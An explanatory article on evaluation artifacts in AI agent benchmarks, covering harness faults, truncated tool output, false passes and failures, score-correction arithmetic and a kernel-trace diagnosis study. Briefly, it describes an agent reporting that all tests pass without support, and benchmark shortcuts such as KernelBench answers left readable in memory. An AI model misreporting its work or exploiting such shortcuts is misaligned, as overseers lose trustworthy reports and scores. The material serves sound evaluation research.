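# Evaluation artifacts in agent transcripts: truncated output, harness faults and the checks that detect them

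## How an agent evaluation is run and scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and chooses its next step. Companies, researchers and government institutes test agents by giving them sets of tasks, known as benchmarks, and counting how many they complete. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that decisions about release, funding and deployment rely on these counts. Ordinary software prepares a computer for the agent to work on, carries out its commands, returns their output, stops the run at some limit and grades the result. A fault in this software can make a capable agent fail or let an agent pass without doing the task.

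An evaluation artifact is a feature of a test result that comes from this machinery and not from the agent's ability. Artifacts are often visible in the transcript but seldom in the score, which reduces each run to a pass or a fail. The transcript, also called a trace or log, is the step-by-step record of a run, including its instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

The harness is all the code around the model. It runs the model, passes it tool output, records the run and has the run graded. The scaffold is the part of the harness directly around the model, made up of its prompts, tools and agent loop. Usage varies, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold.

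### One run, step by step

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 tasks for agents that work at a command line, has a typical layout. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment with the files the task needs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that proves the task can be solved. An invented task of this kind could have the instruction, "The program in this folder should write last month's sales for each shop to a file named `totals.csv`, but it stops with an error. Repair it."

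The harness starts the container and passes the benchmark's instruction to the scaffold. The scaffold adds a list of tools and some general directions, then sends everything to the model. The model returns text consisting of a message with a short plan (run the program first, to see the error) and a tool call, which is a request to execute `python sales.py`. The scaffold extracts the command from the text and passes it to the container, where the program runs and prints 900 lines. A line somewhere in the middle reports a missing column named `shop_id`.

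Those 900 lines are the tool output. The program in the container prints them, and the scaffold determines how many the model sees, since some scaffolds cut long output to a size limit. In this run the model sees the important line. It opens the data file, finds that the column is now named `store_id`, changes the program, runs it again and looks at the new `totals.csv`. Each of these steps is another turn of the loop. The model then submits, with a message that the work is finished. Some runs, called cut-off runs, end before the model submits because they reach a limit on time, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) or because the infrastructure fails.

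Finally, the harness runs the grader, which here is the benchmark's set of tests. The grader compares `totals.csv` with the correct figures and does not use the model's closing message. Anthropic draws the same distinction with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the sales task the figures match, so the run passes.

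Suppose instead that the scaffold had dropped the middle of the output, including the only line about the column. The model might then have guessed and repaired the wrong thing. The grader would have recorded a fail, just as it would for a model that read the line but did not know how to respond to it.

### Scoring by outcome

Agent evaluations usually use outcome-only scoring, which grades a run by its final result and not by how the agent reached it. The UK AI Security Institute most often reports its results as an average pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

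A computer can grade `totals.csv` in a moment and at almost no cost, which is much faster than reading the thousands of transcripts that the AI Security Institute's evaluations produce, each dozens of pages long. The same file also gets the same grade every time, so two laboratories can apply one standard. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Agents also regularly find valid solutions that nobody planned for, and a grader that required a certain sequence of steps would penalise them. Anthropic therefore advises developers that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took.

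Kirgis and colleagues describe the method's appeal as "simple, scalable, and appears objective". A test suite applies the same criteria to every run, but it may be less objective than it appears, because a person chose those criteria and may have chosen whatever was easy to check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluations can be pulled towards abilities that are easy to score automatically. It recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance deals mainly with tests simpler than agent runs, though the network considers many of its practices applicable to agents too. If anything, the problem is worse for agents, because more software stands between the model and the grade.

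### False failures and false passes

A false failure is a run graded as failed even though the agent did succeed, or would have succeeded in a sound test. A false pass is a run graded as passed even though the agent did not show the ability the test is meant to measure. Either error can arise at almost any point in the sales task.

| Part of the run | A fault that could enter there | Resulting error |
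|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text omits the file name that the tests look for | False failure |
| Model message | The company serving the model returns an empty or shortened reply | False failure |
| Tool call | The scaffold misreads a correctly written command | False failure |
| Tool output | The scaffold drops the line that reports the error | False failure |
| Container | A finished `totals.csv` remains from an earlier run | False pass |
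| Submission | The harness collects the file before the program has finished writing it | False failure |
| Grade | The tests reject 1204.50 because they expect 1204.5 | False failure |
| Grade | The tests check only that the file exists | False pass |

Most of these have close counterparts in real benchmarks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, which Anthropic reports, turned up the first: if a task asks for a script without naming a location, and the tests assume one, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. The research group Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the second. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and found that some returned empty or cut-off replies and others refused requests because of rate limits. For that experiment Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer, so the affected companies'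 scores dropped. (For its published results it normally clears such errors first.)

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the faults into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Shortcuts in a task cause false passes, and impossible tasks cause false failures. Outcome validity requires that a positive grade indicates success. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. KernelBench, which tests writing fast code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could get them by reading beyond its own bounds. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes some airline tasks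 that are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A benchmark can both reject correct work and accept incomplete work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks ask agents to add features to existing software. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and a parallel review by software engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass.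 The two reviews disagreed on how common this second flaw was, with the engineers finding it in 9.4% of the benchmark and the pipeline in only 4.1%.

### How errors cancel in the total

Errors in opposite directions offset each other in an average, and a little arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Let p be the share of runs that deserve to pass, a the share of those that the test wrongly fails, and b the share of the remaining runs that it wrongly passes. Then:

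reported pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

In 1,000 runs with p = 0.60, a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, 600 runs should pass and 400 should fail. Of the 600, the test passes 540 and wrongly fails 60. Of the 400, it wrongly passes 20. The reported pass rate is therefore 560 in 1,000, or 56%, only 4 points below the true rate of 60%. But the test misgrades 80 runs (8%), and 60 of the 440 recorded failures (nearly 14%) are false.

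In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They found that a score based on one run per task varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run it uses, so nobody would notice a 4-point gap from the score alone.

The gap can also be zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for tests graded by a language model and finds the point where the two errors cancel. In the notation above, that point is p = b/(a + b), which is one third for these error rates. The reported score is too high below that point and too low above it. If 300 of 900 runs deserve to pass, the test wrongly fails 30 of them and wrongly passes 30 others, so it reports exactly 300 passes even though one run in fifteen has the wrong grade. If an evaluator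 then fixes the cause of the false failures but not the false passes, the score rises to 330, which is less accurate even though fewer runs are misgraded. So a score that stays the same after a repair, or agrees with somebody else's figure, does not show that the test is sound.

These errors also distort comparisons between agents. If a and b are the same for both agents, the errors only shrink the measured gap, so with the figures above, a true lead of 10 points appears as 8.5. But a fault can affect some agents more than others. Suppose a second agent deserves to pass only 57% of its runs but prints shorter output, so the scaffold rarely cuts anything important and a is only 0.02. With b unchanged, it scores 58% and overtakes the better agent.

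When a and b are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate, which is the reported rate minus b, divided by 1 − a − b. Here that gives (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.60. Lee and colleagues credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In practice an evaluator has to estimate a and b from runs that people have graded by hand. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the grader wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and about 200 hand-graded cases are needed to narrow the true rate to an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

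Looking at an agent's answer is not always enough to detect a false failure. Lee and colleagues assume that a person can look at an answer and tell whether it is right. But a person who looks at the `totals.csv` of an agent that never received the error line will agree with the grader that the file is wrong. Only someone who goes back to the transcript has a chance of counting this false failure in a.

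### Artifact or real limitation

A fault in the transcript does not show that the run would have passed without it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* comes close to testing this directly. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks. In the strictest setting, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the resources, such as memory, that the benchmark recommends for the task, and infrastructure errors spoiled 5.8% of the runs. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the pass rate changed only within the range of chance. Most of the agents that crashed had not been on the way to a correct solution, so most of these faults did not change the result.

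Above three times the recommended resources, extra memory began to let agents use methods that had been out of reach, as well as preventing infrastructure errors. Removing the cap cut those errors by another 1.6 points and raised the pass rate by almost 4. For example, one task calls for fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with what is already installed, and stay within the limit.

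Whether the first group's failure is an artifact depends on what the test's makers say they are measuring. If they are measuring whether the model can fit such a statistical model at all, the failure is an artifact of the memory limit. The failure is real if they are measuring whether the model can do so on a small machine, because the limit is then part of the task. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about token limits. A tight token budget that stops the agent early distorts the score in a test of its general capacity for cyberattacks. When a test measures one fixed combination of model, scaffold and budget, the limit is part of what is measured, and the only open question is how far the result applies to other conditions.

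This rule also applies to the scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking. A clumsy scaffold is a real defect to a buyer choosing between finished coding products, but it causes false failures for a researcher measuring what the underlying model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define precisely the ability they want to measure before they run anything. Evaluators who wait until they have seen the failures can choose whichever definition gives the score they want.

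## Cut terminal output in coding agents

In the invented sales task, the outcome depended on whether the scaffold showed the model one particular line out of 900. Most scaffolds for coding agents shorten long output, but they differ widely in how much they keep and which part.

The limits exist mainly to save space. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), and the scaffold resends the transcript on every turn. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Early versions kept all tool output, and one long test run could take up 30,000 tokens. Sessions typically overflowed the context window after 15 to 20 turns. After OpenDev began summarising results and moving anything over 8,000 characters to a file, sessions lasted 30 to 40 turns.

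Long output also costs money more than once. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) calculates the cost of a run in which the transcript only grows. If a tool returns r tokens after turn j of a run with T turns, the model reads those tokens on each of the remaining T − j turns. A 30,000-token test log that arrives after turn 10 of a 97-turn run therefore adds 87 × 30,000, or about 2.6 million, tokens of reading. Providers charge less for text that the model has already processed. If each reading after the first costs a tenth of the normal price, as Kumar assumes, the log still costs as much as 288,000 tokens of new text.

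### Ways of cutting

The simplest way to truncate text is to keep only the beginning. This suits source files, which tend to open with the definitions needed to understand the rest. For example, OpenDev's file reader returns the first 2,000 lines unless the model specifies a different range.

With command output, it often makes more sense to keep the end, because a program that crashes usually prints the error last. A tutorial from the web-hosting company Vercel has readers build a coding agent that keeps the last 5,000 characters of a command's output. It recommends tuning that number by running real tasks and "noticing what hurts".

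Other scaffolds keep the beginning and end of long output and drop the middle. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes some of its own tools as it works. If a command's output is shorter than 10,000 characters, the model gets all of it. Otherwise it gets the first 5,000 and last 5,000 characters, with a count of the characters omitted. OpenDev's shell tool does much the same above 30,000 characters.

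The last common method saves the whole output to a file and shows the model a preview. OpenDev provides a 500-character preview and the file's location. GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot assistant saves large output to a file by default, according to GitHub's *Class LargeToolOutputConfig*. This method loses no output, but the model has to fetch what it needs, which seems to hurt performance in some cases. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites a study in which delivering search results as files lowered accuracy for nine of ten pairs of harness and model. That study could not trace the drop to particular steps in the transcripts. The same paper also cites McMillan (2026), where putting a database's layout in files slightly helped the strongest models and hurt open-weight ones.

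The size limits vary even more than the methods. SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, allows 100,000 characters by default, which Kumar estimates at roughly 25,000 tokens. That is ten times the threshold in Live-SWE-agent, which builds on a smaller relative of SWE-agent. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defaults to 16 × 1,024 bytes, or about 16,000 characters of English text, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*. If a command prints more than 10 MiB, about ten million characters, the model receives an error message, according to UK AISI's *Custom Tools*.

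Some truncation rules cut output to far below the limit that triggers them. A code change at GitLab cuts any tool output above 100 KiB down to 5 KiB. A 99 KiB log reaches the model whole, while a 101 KiB log loses 95% of its text. An agent that adds one more print statement to a program could therefore see far less of the program's output.

### A failure message in the middle of a test log

In a constructed example that uses the Live-SWE-agent rule, an agent has to repair a program that calculates delivery dates. It edits the program and runs a suite of 350 tests, which prints one line per test, about 28,000 characters in all. Test 175 fails because the program returned 1 March instead of 29 February, and the message showing this appears around character 14,000. The suite prints no summary at the end.

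The model receives characters 1 to 5,000 and 23,001 to 28,000, which show about 60 passing tests at each end, and a note that 18,000 characters are missing. It also receives the return code, a number a program gives when it ends, normally 0 for success. Live-SWE-agent includes this code even when it cuts the output, so the code would ordinarily show that something had failed, but not what.

That can be enough to cause a false failure. Xia and colleagues allow each run 250 steps, including one to submit the work. Suppose the cut log arrives at step 248, with a return code of 1. With the whole log, the model could have repaired the leap-year error at step 249 and submitted at step 250. Instead, it searches the log for failures at step 249 and repairs the program at step 250, leaving no step for submitting. The grader receives nothing and records a fail, although the program on the disk is correct.

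With the same cut at step 40, the agent would have lost only one step. If an agent with 200 steps left guesses at the cause and submits a wrong repair, the cut only partly explains the mistake, since the agent could have read the rest of the log but didn't.

The cut can also lead to an unfounded claim of success. Suppose the agent runs the tests through a script whose last command deletes temporary files. The deletion succeeds, so the script returns 0 even if some tests failed. The model receives this return code and truncated output showing about 120 passing tests, so it submits its work and reports that all tests pass.

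As in the sales task, only the grader's own tests determine the score. If one of them covers 29 February, the program correctly fails, but the score doesn't show that the agent also made an unsupported claim. If none does, the program passes, which is a false pass if the task was meant to include leap years. In both cases, the explanation is in the transcript line that gives the number of missing characters.

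Other rules would have treated the same log differently:

| Rule | What the model gets of the 28,000 characters | Is the failure message included? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, limit of 100,000 characters | Everything | Yes |
| GitLab's change, limit of 100 KiB | Everything | Yes |
| Inspect, limit of 16,384 bytes | A little more than half | Only if the cut spares the middle |
| Live-SWE-agent, both ends | The first and last 5,000 | No |
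| Vercel's tutorial, end only | The last 5,000 | No |
| OpenDev, file above 8,000 characters | A 500-character preview and the file's location | Only if the model opens the file |

How often a rule like Live-SWE-agent's hides a message depends on the length of the output. If a short message is equally likely to be anywhere in an output of L characters, the chance that it is cut is about (L − 10,000)/L. That is 17% for 12,000 characters, 64% for the test log and 90% for 100,000 characters. Many real error messages come at the very end, so these figures are probably too high for crashes. They may be about right for test suites that print each failure where it happens.

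### Markers and what agents do next

A truncation marker is the text that a scaffold puts in place of missing output. Some markers contain only a notice that output is missing. Vercel's tutorial agent, for example, adds a short note that the output is "truncated" and that what remains is the last part. Live-SWE-agent's marker also includes advice to try a command that prints less, view a few lines of a file at a time or use a narrower search pattern. The marker in LangChain's *TOO_LARGE_TOOL_MSG*, from a popular library for building agents, gives the location of the saved file and instructions for reading it 100 lines at a time.

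A marker's advice is useful only if the agent can follow it. OpenDev's marker recommends handing a long file to a helper agent. Helpers cannot start helpers of their own, so their marker recommends searching the file piece by piece instead. If a scaffold has kept no copy of the full output, the agent can only recover it by repeating the call, which the markers described in Pydantic's *tool output limits* tell the model to do. This works for a quick search, but less well for a command that takes an hour or changes something each time it runs.

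Kumar provides some evidence on how agents respond to truncated output, using 600 runs from a public collection of coding-agent transcripts. The runs pair each of two scaffolds (SWE-agent and OpenHands) with each of two open-weight models (Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5), for 150 runs per pairing. Kumar searched all 56,164 tool outputs for the scaffolds' truncation markers and found them in 518 (0.92%).

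Fewer than one output in a hundred was cut, but the 518 markers were spread over 367 of the 600 runs, or 61%. The average run has about 94 tool outputs, and if cuts fell at random at this rate, about 58% of runs of that length would contain at least one.

Most output in these runs was short, with a median between 118 and 286 tokens depending on the pairing. Kumar attributes this to the design of the tools, which show one region of a file or a list of search results, and not to truncation. Agents that have only a plain command line may well hit the limits more often.

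Kumar then classified what the agent did next after each cut. In 468 cases the marker contained advice, and 76.9% of the next actions narrowed the query, for example by searching for a specific word. One of those 468 actions ended the run. In the other 50 cases the marker contained no advice, and 44.0% of the next actions narrowed the query. No agent repeated the same command. Kumar concludes that advice seems to help, and recommends that any scaffold that removes text should mark the gap and offer a way to retrieve the content.

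The recommendation is sensible and easy to follow, but the comparison behind it is weak because the agents did not receive the two kinds of marker at random. Each scaffold has its own marker texts, and Kumar gives no breakdown of the 50 bare cases by scaffold, model or tool. If most of them came from one scaffold, or from a tool where narrowing the query makes little sense, the difference may have little to do with the advice. Chance is a smaller concern, since a standard 95% interval around the 44.0% runs from about 31% to 58%, still well below 76.9%.

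An agent can also narrow its query and still miss the content that was cut. For example, searching a test log for "error" will miss failures that the log labels "FAILED". Kumar acknowledges that the transcripts do not show whether agents recovered the right content, and the study does not connect cuts to task success. It therefore does not establish how many false failures truncation causes.

The choice of runs makes this harder still. The collection is training data, and it excludes runs that reached the step limit, were stopped early by the harness or changed no code. The false failure in the test-log example would have been excluded. Kumar points out that the collection would also lack any run in which an agent rereads a huge log until its steps run out.

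A search for truncation markers misses any text that the scaffold drops without adding a marker. In structured data, a cut by position can remove whole records, so the remaining text may look complete.

A different set of logs suggests that agents recover much less often. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) looked at coding agents whose tools return long lists in chunks, such as file paths or a project's open issues. After receiving a shortened list, the agents never asked for the next chunk and went straight on to their next step of reasoning or editing. This conflicts with Kumar less directly than it may seem, because Kumar counted narrower searches, which an agent can run without asking for a second chunk. Still, it suggests that offering more output on request is a weak safeguard. The paper instead tries to improve the selection, so that the item the agent needs is already at the top of the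 first chunk.

### Output that nobody can get back

A scaffold that saves long output to a file can still lose some of it. *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a June 2026 forum post by a user of the command-line version of the coding tool Cursor, reports that the tool cut shell output at 20,000 characters but saved the full text to a file only above 40,000. For output between those limits, the text beyond 20,000 characters was lost. The 28,000-character log in the test example would have fallen into this range.

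A reply in the thread confirmed the diagnosis but gave no date for a fix. It suggested sending a command's output to a file and reading the file, which helps only if the agent knows about the problem before it runs the command. This is one report about one version of a product, and it contains no evidence that the gap changed any test result. It does show that the agent can lose a moderately long log even though it can recover a very long one.

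If the harness records its own cuts, an evaluator has a better way to find such cases than searching for marker text. In Inspect, the log of each tool call has a field that gives the size of the output in bytes before and after a cut, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. An evaluator can use that field to list every run in which Inspect shortened something, whatever marker text it used, and read those runs first. The field would not cover an agent that shortens the output itself, for instance by asking for only the last 20 lines of a test log. The failure message would also be missing from that transcript, but because the agent decided not to look at it.

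## A fault-finding agent that lost a third of its tool results

Cutting the middle of a test log removes different information from one run to the next, but many tools return structured data in a fixed order, so a size limit removes the same kind of information every time. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) reports this fault in an agent that diagnoses computer problems. The agent's scaffold had damaged a third of all tool results before the model read them.

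The agent works from traces of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which shares out processor time, memory and storage among running programs. A kernel trace lists low-level events on the computer under investigation in time order. It is separate from the transcript, which records the agent's investigation. The researchers injected the faults deliberately, so they knew the right diagnosis in advance.

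Sehgal and colleagues describe an agent's context as the product of a five-stage pipeline, and they measured a failure at each stage. For example, an agent can use up its step budget, or the software can compute a result and then drop it. Most of the study concerns how the scaffold shortened long results by cutting their text at a fixed length.

### How a slice deletes a whole field

The tools returned their results as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Curly brackets enclose a record and square brackets enclose a list. The following invented result has two fields, the first listing processes (running programs) that started early in the trace and the second listing those that started late. Each record gives a process number and that process's waiting time in milliseconds.

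```
{"early":[{"pid":101,"wait_ms":3},{"pid":102,"wait_ms":4},{"pid":103,"wait_ms":2}],"late":[{"pid":240,"wait_ms":910}]}
```

The text is 118 characters long. Process 240 waited 910 milliseconds and no other process waited more than 4, so it is the obvious suspect. If the scaffold passes on only the first 70 characters, the model receives this:

```
{"early":[{"pid":101,"wait_ms":3},{"pid":102,"wait_ms":4},{"pid":103,"
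```

The model gets two early records and a fragment of the third. The whole `late` field is missing, including its name, so the model can't tell from the text that the tool returned such a list. A JSON parser will also report an error, because one quotation mark, one square bracket and two curly brackets are unclosed.

The slice kept 59% of the characters but cut all of the evidence. Whether a field survives depends on how much text comes before it, regardless of the field's own length or importance. If the tool had written `late` first, the same 70 characters would have included the suspect and one early process. In a busier trace, the first list would be longer and push the second even further past the limit.

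Repeating the run does not help, because the same tool call on the same trace produces the same text, cut at the same point. Evaluators repeat runs to average out chance, but averaging sixty runs that all lack the `late` field does not remove the error.

### What 720 runs showed

Across 720 runs, the scaffold truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%), which left each of those results as broken JSON. This rate is far higher than the 0.92% that Kumar found in coding agents, whose tools mostly return short text.

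The limit saved space that the agent didn't need, since the largest prompt in any run filled 5.75% of the model's context window. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent was running out of context would have missed the problem.

The loss was also uneven across fields. One field reached the model in only 4.7% of calls, while another field in the same results reached it in 99.3%. An average delivery rate of 52% would misrepresent both fields.

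The faulty process's start time determined which of the two fields held the evidence. The agent's diagnoses scored 40 to 55 out of 60 (67% to 92%) when the evidence was in the field that nearly always arrived, but only 0 to 24 (0% to 40%) when it was in the field that seldom arrived.

The cut may well have caused the wrong diagnoses, but the start times of the processes may also explain them, since start time can affect more than a process's place in a JSON object. A process that starts late may, for instance, leave fewer events in the trace or have symptoms that overlap with those of other processes. The faults with missing evidence were also the ones with a particular timing, so it isn't possible to tell the two explanations apart from the field data. Sehgal and colleagues leave the question open, and ran further tests to get closer to an answer.

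The best score in the second group was 24 correct diagnoses out of 60, even though the agent almost never received the relevant field. It could have guessed, received one of the rare complete results, or found the evidence through a different tool call. The last possibility became important in the controlled experiment.

### Replaying the results without a model

Sehgal and colleagues next replayed 864 real tool results from 31 runs. They passed each stored, complete result through the cutting code again and counted what came out. A replay doesn't involve a model, so the outcome is the same every time, and any difference between two cutting rules comes from the rules themselves.

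One of these results, from a trace recorded on a production system, was 33,370 characters long. It contained 118 records in its earlier part and 128 in its later part, and all the evidence of the fault was in the later part. The scaffold truncated the result, so the agent received 30 of the early records and none of the later ones.

If the 246 records are about equally long and make up nearly all of the text, each takes about 136 characters. Thirty of them fill about 4,000 characters, an eighth of the result. The evidence would begin after 118 records, at about character 16,000, so the limit would have had to be about four times as high to include even the first of the late records.

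The cut affected about 22 of the 864 calls in the replay (2.5%), compared with 34% of the results in the field data. These figures describe different sets of calls. The cut rate depends on how long the results are, which in turn depends on which tools the agent calls and how much activity the traces contain.

The field data point to such a mixture. If the 4.7% covers every call that returns the two fields, the scaffold must have cut at least 95% of the results from those calls. Such calls can then have made up no more than about 36% of the total, and nearly all other results must have come through whole, or the overall rate would have been higher than 34%. In a set of runs where the agent seldom makes these calls, the same code could easily cut only 2.5% of results. This explanation is inferred from the published rates, but it doesn't require the cutting code to have changed.

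So neither percentage would apply to another agent, or even to the same agent with other traces. A low rate is not very reassuring either, because the production result, which lost every record of the fault, counts as only one of the 864 calls.

### More work for the same answers

The controlled experiment compared the original cut with a repaired version in 145 runs. Before seeing the results, the researchers registered what they would test and what they expected, which was that the cut would lower the agent's accuracy.

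The agent diagnosed the fault correctly in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired output and in 15 of 15 with the cut output. The one-run difference means nothing by itself. But the 15 correct diagnoses limit how much harm the cut is likely to have done, because an agent with a true success rate below about 82% would have less than a 5% chance of that result. On this task, at least, the cut cannot have reduced accuracy to the 40% or less seen in the field data.

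However, the agent made 43% more tool calls when its tool output was cut than when the output was repaired (76 versus 53), and it used roughly twice as much computation. In a third condition, it made 68 calls.

Sehgal and colleagues report this extra computation as a lower yield. Yield measures how much an agent achieves for the work it does, so two agents with the same accuracy can have different yields. It was 0.61 with the repaired output, 0.34 in the middle condition and 0.31 with the cut output. A drop by half is about what one would expect if an agent used twice the computation to get the same number of right answers.

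They attribute the unchanged accuracy to the agent having a second route to the answer. In the invented JSON example, a model that never received the `late` field might find that none of the early processes had waited long, request a list of all process numbers and look up each one until it reached process 240. It would need several more calls, but its diagnosis would be just as correct, so outcome-only scoring would give it the same grade as an agent that had read the answer in the first result.

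Kumar's coding agents did the same thing on a smaller scale. After output was cut, they often searched again with a narrower query, which the complete output might have made unnecessary. Kumar did not measure how much these searches added to a whole run, whereas the kernel-trace experiment compared the totals with and without the cut.

Developers usually limit the size of tool results to save tokens, but here the limit led the agent to use about twice the computation. Although a larger result would have made each later prompt longer, the agent would have needed fewer prompts. Cutting output probably does save money when a tool returns mostly useless text.

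As in the delivery-date example, extra work can make an agent fail a test that has a step limit. With a limit of 60 tool calls, an agent that needs 53 finishes, but one that needs 76 does not. With a limit of 100, both pass and the fault doesn't affect the score.

The researchers also found an error in their own scorer, the program that decides whether a diagnosis is right. Correcting it raised the number of correct diagnoses in one set of 15 runs from 2 to 14, although the agent's work was the same. The results with repaired and truncated output differed by only one run, so a faulty scorer could have created or hidden a much larger effect than the one under study.

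### Does the cut lower accuracy?

The fairest test of whether truncation does harm is a case where the agent has no other easy way to find the fault. The production trace may be such a case. When the researchers reran the agent on it, the agent found the fault in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired output and in 0 of 5 with the truncated output.

The difference is in the direction originally suspected, but 11 runs are very few. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split like this. If the cut makes no difference, the same three runs would have succeeded under either condition. There are 165 ways to pick three runs out of 11, and in 20 of them all three are among the six with repaired output. The probability is therefore 20/165, or about 0.12.

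This test is one-sided, so it counts only results in favour of the repair. A two-sided test also counts splits at least as surprising in the other direction and gives about 0.18. Neither result is below 0.05, the common threshold for rejecting chance.

The threshold should not be relied on too heavily with so few runs. One more success with the repaired output (4 of 6 against 0 of 5) would have lowered the one-sided probability to about 0.045. Zero successes in five runs is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. The rerun is reason to suspect that the cut lowers accuracy on this trace and to repeat the test with more runs. If the same proportions held with eight runs on each side, 4 of 8 against 0 of 8, the one-sided probability would be about 0.04.

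Besides adding more runs, researchers can get a clearer answer by removing some of the chance variation. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* does this for agents that use PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The researchers took recorded runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 131 numerical questions, stopped each one just after its first successful simulation, and had the agent continue from the same history in two ways. In one, the tool result included the simulator's report. In the other, the agent got a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted.

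They did this three times for each question. The agent answered 280 of 393 questions correctly with the report in view and 243 of 393 with the table of contents. The difference is 9.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 14.5. Both continuations in each pair started from the same simulation, and the agent could not run another, so differences in simulation quality cannot explain the gap.

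The report in this experiment remained available in a file, so the result does not measure the effect of deleting data. But the design would suit the kernel-trace agent. A researcher could stop a run at the first damaged result and continue it once with the cut text and once with the whole text. Letting the agent call its other tools would show how often it works around the loss, while disabling them would show the effect of the missing field alone.

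### Seven frameworks and a repair

Sehgal and colleagues also examined seven frameworks for building agents and found that two cut tool output in the same unsafe way, by position and without regard to its structure, so the fault is not limited to their own agent. But seven frameworks are a small sample, and developers can often choose among several tools and settings within one framework.

LangChain's *get_buffer_string*, for example, documents a function that turns a list of messages into one piece of text. In its XML format, the function cuts the results of server tools to 500 characters. This may be the kind of cut the survey refers to, but the function returns a new string, so the effect depends on how a developer uses it. A model given that string loses everything after the first 500 characters of each server tool result, but the agent loses nothing if the string is only displayed to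 developers.

LangChain's tool for running commands gives more information about what it cuts. According to the source code reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *_run_shell_tool()*, it adds a note to shortened output with the limit and the total number of lines observed, which shows the model roughly how much is missing. The tool can also apply a limit in bytes, again with a note of the total. Developers set these limits, according to LangChain's *ShellToolMiddleware*, so two agents built on the same tool can lose different amounts of output.

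A line limit works well for text with one record per line but is less useful for JSON. It never shortens an object written on a single line, and if an object spans several lines, cutting it between lines leaves brackets open.

The survey is also out of date for at least one framework. It lists CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, at version 0.11.2. CrewAI (2025) released version 1.0.0a1 on 30 September 2025, about thirteen months before the study appeared, and has since reached version 1.15.20. One of the later fixes changed how the framework handles tool results, preserving them when the final answer is empty. The count of two in seven shows that the fault occurs in several places, but not how common it is in current software. Sehgal and colleagues propose a larger survey, drawing on published collections of eleven harnesses and thirteen scaffolds, that would replay stored results through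 each cutter.

Their own repair is row-aware, which means that it removes whole records and leaves the JSON intact. Applied to the invented result, a cutter of this kind could keep one record from each list:

```
{"early":[{"pid":101,"wait_ms":3}],"late":[{"pid":240,"wait_ms":910}]}
```

This text is also exactly 70 characters long, so it fits the same limit as the damaged version. A program can parse it, and it includes the process that caused the problem.

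This example favors a row-aware cutter because the `late` list has only one record. With 128 records, the cutter would still have to leave some out, possibly including the one that matters, though the output would at least show that the list exists. Adding the number of records removed from each list would help, since the shortened object otherwise looks complete. Broken JSON has an advantage here because its unclosed brackets show that something is missing.

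Keeping both ends of the text is a simpler alternative, and it works well in this example. The first 35 characters contain one early record, and the last 35 contain the entire `late` field. But the result is still invalid JSON, and if the object had a third field in the middle, the cut would remove that instead.

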